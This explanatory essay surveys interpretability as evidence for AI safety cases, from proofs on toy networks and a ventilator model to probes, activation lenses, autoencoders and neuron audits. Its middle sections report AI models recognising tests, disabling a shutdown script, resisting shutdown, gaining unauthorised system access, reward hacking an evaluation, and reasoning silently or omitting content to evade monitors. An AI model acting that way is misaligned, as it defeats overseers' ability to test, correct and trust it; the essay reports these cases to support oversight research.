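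The guarantees do measure how faithful an explanation is. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues got higher guarantees for the networks that fitted their explanation more closely.

Progress on larger networks has been slow. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes programs that search image networks for circuits and prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network on every input within a continuous region. This is useful, but a circuit can pass that test without anyone understanding it. People have also had to write a new compact proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) shows how a program could construct one from features found automatically across all of a network's layers. When tested on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for some steps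 within single layers but none for the whole model, because the proof treats features as acting separately and their interactions add too much error.

As of late 2026, people still appear to have explained only tiny networks to this standard, each trained on a single mathematical task. The story model is about 4,000 times larger than the networks that pick the largest number. Steerling-8B, which is small for a language model, is about 240 times larger than the story model.

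### What a safety engineer would gain

A complete explanation would restore much of the traceability that training removes. In the addition network, an engineer could trace the requirement to add modulo 113 through the formulas to five waves, and then to the neurons and weights that handle each wave. She could also choose better tests. For example, if she knew that a network averages points on a circle, she would know to test pairs of numbers on opposite sides.

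In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes what this would mean for large models. It wants engineers to be able to trace a bad output to its cause, compare two versions of a model and change one mechanism without disturbing the rest. Its main example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", but they had no tool that could identify the specific fault. Goodfire admits that success isn't guaranteed, and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can explain.

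Critics can object that researchers chose tasks whose answers they already knew. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the formulas in their network because they were familiar trigonometry. Addition modulo 113 doesn't require a neural network, and anyone who had one could check all 12,769 sums in a moment. Olah himself says that studying toy networks with few inputs makes full understanding easy by "dodging the problem". *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis would be challenging even for other modular operations, because some of them have no known formula to look for.

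Researchers can, however, discover methods they weren't expecting, at least in small networks and small parts of larger ones. Nobody had described the Pizza before Zhong and colleagues found it in a network. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons puzzled them until they realised that such a contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

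The objection is harder to answer for proofs. Gross and colleagues could guarantee a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs because "the largest of four numbers" defines the right answer for each one. For pedestrian detection, engineers have right answers only for the photographs that have been labelled, and they can measure the network's accuracy on those by running it, without needing an explanation.

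## The view that partial explanations suffice if each answers a stated question

An engineer who can't define the right answer for every image can still ask narrower questions about a pedestrian detector, such as whether it responds to people's legs or to the pavement they usually stand on. An explanation that answered that question would leave most of the network unexplained, but it could support one claim in a safety case. Some people think engineers should expect no more than this from an explanation and should get the rest of their evidence elsewhere.

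Two groups reached this view separately. Safety engineers at the University of York, including John McDermid, Yan Jia, Zoe Porter and Ibrahim Habli, started from safety cases and looked for places where an explanation could help. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic initially hoped to explain whole networks. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that this was no longer its main aim, and Anthropic's did the same a year later.

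### When to take a patient off a ventilator

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues worked with Tom Lawton of Bradford Royal Infirmary on the example of a model that would use 25 pieces of information about a patient to predict whether the patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. A ventilator breathes for a patient through a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long causes more discomfort and a greater risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was that the prediction be "timely". This is about as hard to trace to a line of code as the requirement to "recognise pedestrians".

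Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model on the same intensive-care records, using the pneumonia study's measure of accuracy. A convolutional neural network, which looks for the same patterns at different positions in its input, scored 0.923. The best readable model, a weighted sum of the inputs, scored 0.827. They say developers should prefer a readable model if it performs about as well, but here it didn't, so they chose the network.

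That gap seems to contradict Rudin's claim that opaque models have no real advantage on tabular data. But the researchers did not try an additive model with curves, the kind that matched the opaque methods on pneumonia. Their random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored lower than a single decision tree (0.748 against 0.808). This is unusual, and suggests that they may have tuned the network more carefully than the other models.

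The researchers used their first explanation to choose the training data. Some patients in the records had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and the networks' accuracy differed only slightly. Then they picked a patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained with the failed removals wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to come off the ventilator.

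To find out why, they used influence functions. These estimate how the error on one test case would change if one training case counted for slightly more, so nobody has to retrain the network once for each case. The formula is

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training).

Each ∇L lists how the error on one case changes as each weight changes, and H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. Roughly, a training case helps if fitting it moves the weights in a direction that also reduces the error on the test case. Among the 15 training patients whose data did most to worsen this prediction, three had needed the tube again. The researchers decided to leave all such patients out of the training data.

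This evidence is weak because the researchers examined only one prediction, and three out of 15 means little unless we know what share of all the training patients had failed removals. But they had a good medical reason to suspect these patients' records, and the explanation let them check that suspicion when the accuracy figures didn't help.

### Dividing credit among the inputs

The researchers also needed to show that the network relied on signs a doctor would accept. Feature attribution can help because it divides the credit for an output among the inputs. A popular method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players.

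Suppose a model's output is 10 with neither of two inputs, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. Together the inputs add 50, but how much each one adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley values are the averages, 30 for A and 20 for B, and they add up to 50. With n inputs, the value for input i is

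φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v is the model's output when only those inputs are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the ventilator model's 25 inputs, there are about 34 million combinations to evaluate for each patient. Programs such as SHAP therefore usually estimate the values.

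B adds 10 on its own and 30 after A, but an engineer who sees only the average of 20 can't tell that the inputs reinforce each other. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the program has to substitute a value, and the result depends on which value it uses.

The braking rule's score, for example, is 2v − g, so at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres the score is 10. That is 30 higher than the score for a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres, and 20 of the difference is attributed to speed. It is 60 higher than the score for a car travelling at 25 metres per second with a gap of 100 metres, but now 70 is attributed to the gap and −10 to speed, as though speed were a reason not to brake. Both calculations are correct, so an attribution means little unless the engineer knows which comparison was used.

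Jia and colleagues used a related method called DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. For the reference, they set every input to its lowest recorded value, a combination no real patient would have. When they averaged the results over all patients, the most important input was a sedation score, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode, and two air pressures. The ranking fitted the opinions of doctors they consulted, and much of it matched a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

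The importance of the ventilator's mode could be less reassuring than it looks, because doctors choose the mode. A doctor who thinks a patient is nearly ready may switch her to a mode that lets her breathe for herself. The network could then do well partly by detecting a decision the doctor had already made, much as the pneumonia model learned from the intensive care that asthma patients had received. The ranking can't show whether this happened, but it gives an engineer a reason to check.

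### What would have changed the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a car that braked when travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres would not have braked if the gap had been 40 metres. Programs search for the input closest to the original that produces a different output. They can favour inputs that differ in few values and rule out impossible changes, such as making a patient younger.

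The ventilator model gave one 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that she should stay on the ventilator. A program found that these five changes would lower her score to 0.44:

| Input | Recorded value | Changed value |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Completed |
| Air pressure kept in the lungs after each breath | 10 | 5 |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/ASSIST/AutoFlow | PCV+ |
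| Breaths per minute | 24 | 26 |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | 124 | 108 |

The program also found a different set of five changes, and one of nine. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness for this patient, because the program had to change at least five inputs to reverse the prediction. They acknowledge that they would need to examine many more patients. Even for this one, there may be a smaller set that the program did not find.

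Some of the changes make obvious sense, such as completing the breathing trial. It is less clear why slightly faster breathing and less oxygen in the blood should count in favour of removing the tube. The search may have produced these two changes by accident, or the network may have learned something odd. A doctor could help an engineer decide which.

A hurried reader could also mistake the table for medical advice. It lists changes that would alter the network's prediction, but making those changes to the ventilator might not help the patient. Jia and colleagues want doctors to use such examples to find relevant information, then make their own plans. Nobody had used the model on patients at the time of writing.

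### Where the explanations enter the safety case

Jia and colleagues arranged their argument as a tree. The top claim is that the network meets its safety requirement, and the branches follow the stages of development. Explanations support three of the claims lower down:

| Claim | Explanation used as evidence | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training reflected the safety requirement | Influential training patients | Evidence about the other training choices |
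| The network relies on clinically valid signs | Ranking of inputs, reviewed by doctors | Proof that the ranking is faithful |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Results for many more patients |

The paper lists the gaps in the first and third rows, and the second follows from its discussion of how hard it is to judge explanations. Other branches depend on the accuracy tests, the quality of the data and conventional checks that programmers built the software correctly. Jia and colleagues say that all this would not be enough to justify using the network on patients, and that hospitals would often need clinical trials as well. The team would also have to regenerate the explanations after every model update.

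They accept Rudin's point that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. They also say that an explanation describes what a model does without showing that it should do it, and they leave that judgement to doctors. This division of labour is sensible because a doctor who can't dispute a score of 0.923 can still dispute a claim that the network is right to rely on the ventilator's mode.

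### Checking an explanation against random weights

Her objection would be pointless if the ranking did not match what the network computes. For methods that highlight the important parts of an image, researchers have a simple check: they replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and run the method again. If the highlighting barely changes, it could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

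Some methods failed this check. Their images may have looked convincing because they traced the outline of a dog, which is in the photograph whatever the weights are. Jia and colleagues report that two common methods passed: gradients, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM, which highlights regions of the image. But another evaluation rated GradCAM among the most reliable methods and did not single out gradients, so researchers still lacked an agreed standard in 2022.

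An explanation can also pass the check and still be wrong, because passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. The DeepMind team now recommends a harder test, in which researchers use their explanation to predict the effect of a change, then make the change and see whether they were right.

### Two laboratories change direction

Neel Nanda, who leads that team, was also the lead author of the explanation of the addition network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, and said they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own.

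Several obstacles make neural networks hard to explain. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the disabled part did. Language models now write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and use tools along the way, so a single decision may involve thousands of passes through the network. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, also remains a problem. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate those features, leave a substantial error in their reconstructions, and one team found them disappointing on several practical tests.

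Nanda, Engels and colleagues think networks contain some readable structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that they are willing to leave unexplained. A safety engineer might be less comfortable with this, because rare, serious failures could come from that tail.

Some researchers now start with a safety problem and choose a "proxy task", a measurable test on current models that should show whether their work is making progress. They try the simplest methods first. They are in a hurry because they think very capable AI could arrive within two to five years.

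One of their examples comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. They then subtracted that direction from the activations while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

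The researchers understood very little of what happened inside the model, but they learned enough to show that the 0% should not be relied on. The 8% is less certain, because subtracting the direction may have disturbed something else that affects misbehaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt this but think it is important to check.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had focused on fully explaining networks by breaking them into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research.

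Part of the reason is that Anthropic has real incidents to investigate. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that interpretability is well suited to finding this out.

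### Why Gemini disabled a shutdown script

The DeepMind team's own investigation began with a model that seemed to resist being turned off. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, where it had to enter a command to get each new problem. Its instructions included a warning that the machine would shut down before it had finished all the problems. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did.

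Although this looked like an attempt at self-preservation, the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting suggested that it was confused. It had been told to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, could not do both, and sometimes put the problems first. The researchers predicted that a clearer instruction would fix this. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

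For an engineer this is a good partial explanation, because it answered a specific question and led to a correct prediction. The explanation doesn't apply to every model. In follow-up work by Palisade, another research group, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Examining the internals of such an advanced model takes a lot of resources, so the team started with the simplest methods, and reading and changing text was enough. If that always worked, safety engineers would not need to examine the weights.

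### When written reasoning is not enough

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, thought that monitoring a model's written reasoning was promising and recommended more of it, but they warned that it was imperfect and might not last.

By December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had evidence that they were right to worry. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

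For example, models can now do much more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

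OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects the problem to get worse as models improve. It used two indirect measures, how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it writes, and acknowledges that neither perfectly predicts whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour. But if a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything, an investigator will have to look at its activations to learn how.

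### Reading the activations

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. Researchers run a model on examples that they have labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the activations in one layer. They then train a formula to predict the label from those activations:

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and training sets the starting value b and the weights w₁ to wₙ. Suppose a layer has only three neurons, with weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, and b is −1. Activations of 2, 0.5 and 1 give a score of 1.5, which the formula from the pneumonia model turns into a probability of 82%. Activations of 2, 1 and 0.2 give a score of −0.6 and a probability of 35%. Probes need little enough computation to run while a model is working.

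Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking from a clear signal in models' activations. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Detecting it matters more now that models act on their own. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to work out how to cheat on an evaluation.

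But a probe, like the ventilator network, can learn something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training examples. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. This detector could do very well on a test full of admissions and still miss strategic deception.

A probe also answers only the question its designers chose. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is more open-ended. It is meant to show which words or concepts a model is representing partway through its work. If a model were asked for the currency of the country where Mount Fuji is, the lens might show "Japan" in a middle layer, even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

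A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input rises slightly. The Jacobian lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. It then uses the average to convert a layer's activations into scores for words, and the highest-scoring words are the readout.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original lens gave every position equal weight, so positions with very noisy values corrupted the average. The small trained braking network shows how an unusual case can have this effect. At 20 metres per second, its output responds to a slight increase in speed like this:

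| Gap (metres) | Neurons switched on | Change in output per extra metre per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | h1 | 2.00 |
| 39.9 | h1 and h2 | 3.99 |
| 50 | h2 | 1.99 |

The plain average is 2.66, although the network responds at a rate of about 2 except in a narrow band where both neurons are on. The improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that produce poor readouts. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

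In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into whole sentences. They train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

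Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this down. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. They also found that AI agents given the tool were better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

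### How far to trust the translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. Suppose an activation represents only that the user works in healthcare, and the tool describes her as a nurse in Leeds. If the second copy can still reconstruct the activation, training may do little to remove the invented details. On the researchers' tests, the descriptions became more informative during training, but informative descriptions can still contain mistakes.

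*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, similarly objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the tool may invent the thoughts people want to monitor. This is a serious problem for an engineer who has only the description, but less so for an investigator who treats it as a lead and then tests it, as Anthropic did.

Monitoring is more demanding because nobody can investigate every case. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and seriously misbehaves in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the misbehavior and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tasks will produce nine correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to examine roughly 1,100 alarms for each real case they found, and the monitor would miss one case.

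Anthropic already uses tools of this kind as a basis for monitors on its working systems, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is close to the York position that an explanation strengthens a safety case but isn't sufficient on its own.

### What critics think the laboratories gave up

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, thinks DeepMind's team is too pessimistic. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that researchers are finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. The addition network supports the latter claim, because researchers could predict its answers for years without knowing that their explanation of its middle step was wrong.

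Others object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and their team disagrees about how much to do. They want some researchers to keep doing it, but think too many in the field already do, given the value of the work. Another commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable.

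*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another forum post, takes a middle position. It agrees with DeepMind's team that researchers need to test their ideas against real behaviour and data, but argues that both camps overlook something.

The most important objection for safety assurance is that partial explanations may not provide guarantees. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that fully understanding a model might let people be sure that it was honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what partial explanations could offer instead. Nanda answers, in an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that models are too messy for anyone to understand them well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

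The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarises the alternative as detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, each 90% of the time, and filling the gaps with other techniques. Detecting about 81% overall would be very useful for investigating an incident, but much less useful for showing that a model has no dangerous aim, because the aim could be in the other 19%.

The York engineers' model makes one prediction about one kind of patient, so they can write down the main hazards, decide what to ask about each, and rely on clinical trials for much of what the explanations leave out. A company that releases a general language model has a harder task because it can't list every use or every way the model might go wrong. It can still answer the questions it has thought of, such as whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but it will have no explanation ready for hazards nobody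 has thought to ask about.

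## Do networks have parts that can be named, and how much do those parts explain?

A company would be more likely to find hazards nobody had thought of if it had a list of a model's parts and what each one does. It could check the list for surprises, as an engineer might check an inherited program for functions missing from the design document. This works only if people can name the network's parts. Even then, the list won't help much if the named parts account for little of what the model does, or if nobody can tell what they do together.

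### The neuron for cats and cars

The neuron is the obvious part to start with. For years the standard objection to starting there was InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. When Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it in 2020, they saw nothing in common between the two. A label for such a neuron isn't much use, because an engineer who sees that it is active can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

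The leading explanation was superposition. If a network needs more features than it has neurons, it can represent each feature as a combination of activations, called a direction, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Suppose a network has two neurons, which can take negative values, and three features to represent. It could use (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a tree, which are three directions equally spaced around a circle. To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and treats anything negative as zero:

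| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Tree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the scores are perfect, even though neither neuron stands for anything in particular. When a cat and a car appear together, each gets half its proper score. This does little harm if features rarely occur together, and larger networks have much more room. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/64, so far more than 4,096 features can fit with little interference. But the overlaps add up, and with a hundred other features present at full strength, a score would typically be off by about 0.16.

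If networks work like this, labelling neurons one by one is mostly a waste of time, and researchers have to recover the hidden directions first.

### Splitting activations with a second network

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for that. The autoencoder takes a layer's activations, x, turns them into a longer list of feature values, f, and tries to rebuild the activations from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

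x̂ = W₂f + b₁

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following total as small as possible over a large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty for using features. The penalty makes training favour descriptions that use only a few features each. Without it, the autoencoder could blend hundreds of features for every input, and few of them would mean anything. A person or a language model then looks at what activates each feature and names it.

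The penalty also makes features come out weaker than they are. Suppose one feature is present with strength s, and λ is 0.1. The total is then (s − f)² + 0.1f, which is smallest when f = s − 0.05. A feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.95, and anything weaker than 0.05 disappears. Researchers have designed variants that shrink features less, but the reconstructions are still incomplete.

What autoencoders leave out greatly affects the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that when researchers put reconstructed activations back into a single layer, the model's predictions usually become about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many people missed this because papers reported the plain increase in prediction error, which makes a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 look the same as a rise from 4.5 to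 5.0, although the first is much worse. Neel Nanda replied that converting the damage into computing power is difficult. Autoencoders have also improved since 2024, but tracing a circuit means using reconstructions in several layers at once, so the losses can accumulate.

The list of features also depends on how the autoencoder divides up concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two known problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger autoencoder may replace a single feature for dogs with separate features for each breed. Absorption is worse for an engineer, because it leaves gaps in a general feature. For example, a feature for words beginning with L might fail to respond to "lion" because the feature for lions already covers it.

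In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing practical results from autoencoders and gave the research lower priority. In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to use features to detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples, but an ordinary linear probe did better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had looked for difficult conditions where the features might help probes, such as very few examples or wrong labels. The features seemed promising for spotting poor data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods did about as well.

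*Position* (2025), a paper defending autoencoders, replies that these tests all involved concepts the researchers already had in mind, and that autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought of. The distinction is fair, and a company worried about unknown hazards would want to find such concepts. Autoencoders can find an unexpected hazard, but because they leave out part of the activations, finding one doesn't show that there are no others.

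### Cammarata's reversal

Nick Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 paper on the cat and car neuron and now works at Goodfire, no longer believes the paper's explanation. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons are the parts they should study.

Cammarata now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on his essay, the neuron's activation rises for a fox's pointed face, a burst of flame and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, and falls for balls, wheels and round faces. The old method of adjusting an image to raise the neuron's activation tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects, because the training photographs contained so many cats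 and dogs.

Leiphone reports that the neurons in another famous example detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, as both dogs and cars often are. The example had seemed to show the network storing its car feature among a group of dog neurons. Cammarata adds that he never saw a second circuit like it and knows of nobody who has published one.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

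The V shape is a good explanation because it covers flames and fireboats, which are very unlike cats and cars. Recursive generalization is harder to judge. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron whose response spreads from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. With that many links, a person could connect almost any two things. Following the neuron through training, as Cammarata has done with some neurons, is a much better test than thinking of a connection afterwards. An engineer would still have to know everything else the neuron responds to before relying on its label.

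Cammarata's strongest evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the original, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He changed the design in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are now easy to interpret, and that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes are also broadly readable.

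Leiphone reports that in another experiment he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under the superposition hypothesis, we would expect the neurons in such a small layer to each respond to unrelated things. Instead, each of the ten covered a broader but still recognisable category, such as curves and rings facing any direction. This is strong evidence against superposition in that layer, but it doesn't rule it out in language models, which have to represent far more unrelated facts.

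### How 2% became 90%

Cammarata's team audited Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic scored neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't suggest what it did.

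These figures make it sound as though neurons became about 50 times more readable in three years, but almost everything about the measurement changed:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 at OpenAI, a one-layer model at Anthropic | Qwen3-32B |
| Tools | Descriptions by people or a language model, based on sample texts | AI agents and newer ways of tracing what affects a neuron |
| What counts as success | A description that fits the neuron's activations | One main job for each pole, often with small related offshoots |

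The InceptionV1 work separates the effects of some of these changes. Leiphone says that the original network became much more readable when Cammarata examined it with the new tools, so the old tools were part of the problem. He also retrained the original design and still got messy deep layers, which the newer design avoids, so the design matters too, at least for images.

Cammarata says the share of neurons with one job depends on where people set the threshold for weak activations and what they count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If he counts only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in some small samples do not respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. He calls the 90% figure a rough pointer and doubts that a single score matters much.

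These numbers are not enough to determine how much of the improvement in language models is real. Someone could find out by running the new tools on GPT-2, then scoring the results for both GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B by the 2023 rules.

The best contrary evidence comes from experiments with people. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated part of a network, then asked them which of two new images would activate it strongly. Across more than 130,000 answers about nine networks, none of the newer networks proved easier to understand than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and some of the latest seemed harder.

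The participants could not experiment on the networks, so better tools might have helped them. Cammarata had also changed the design deliberately and looked mainly at one layer. Even so, the participants had to make predictions that the experimenters could mark right or wrong. An engineer should give such a test more weight than a researcher's opinion that a neuron makes sense.

Others think the essay promises too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Cammarata himself said some people had taken his claims too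 far.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Other studies provide firmer evidence that neurons are useful units. Most of a language model's neurons are in layers called MLP blocks. Researchers comparing neurons with autoencoder features had often measured each block's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons, and concluded that the features gave much smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller than those based on block outputs. They closed the remaining gap between neurons and features with a better method for estimating each neuron's effect.

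Their main test was grammar. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers let a small set of neurons work normally, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how far "are" was ahead. They calculated

faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with no neurons) / (lead with the whole model − lead with no neurons),

where "no neurons" means that every neuron has its average value. If "are" leads by 4 points in the whole model, by 3.6 with the circuit and by 0 with no neurons, the faithfulness is 0.9. They then did the opposite, averaging out the circuit and leaving everything else alone, to check that no other neurons could do the job. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, from a model that has about 459,000. The model's attention worked normally throughout, so the 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism.

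*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up Cammarata's essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many small networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the neuron was switched off, that model's predictions of its strong activations repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible repair of this kind. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

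The 73% is more informative than the 95%, because the 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. "Names of American states" would probably pass it as a description of a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that also has a rare second role involving tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons have several meanings. The rare second meaning may be the important one for safety.

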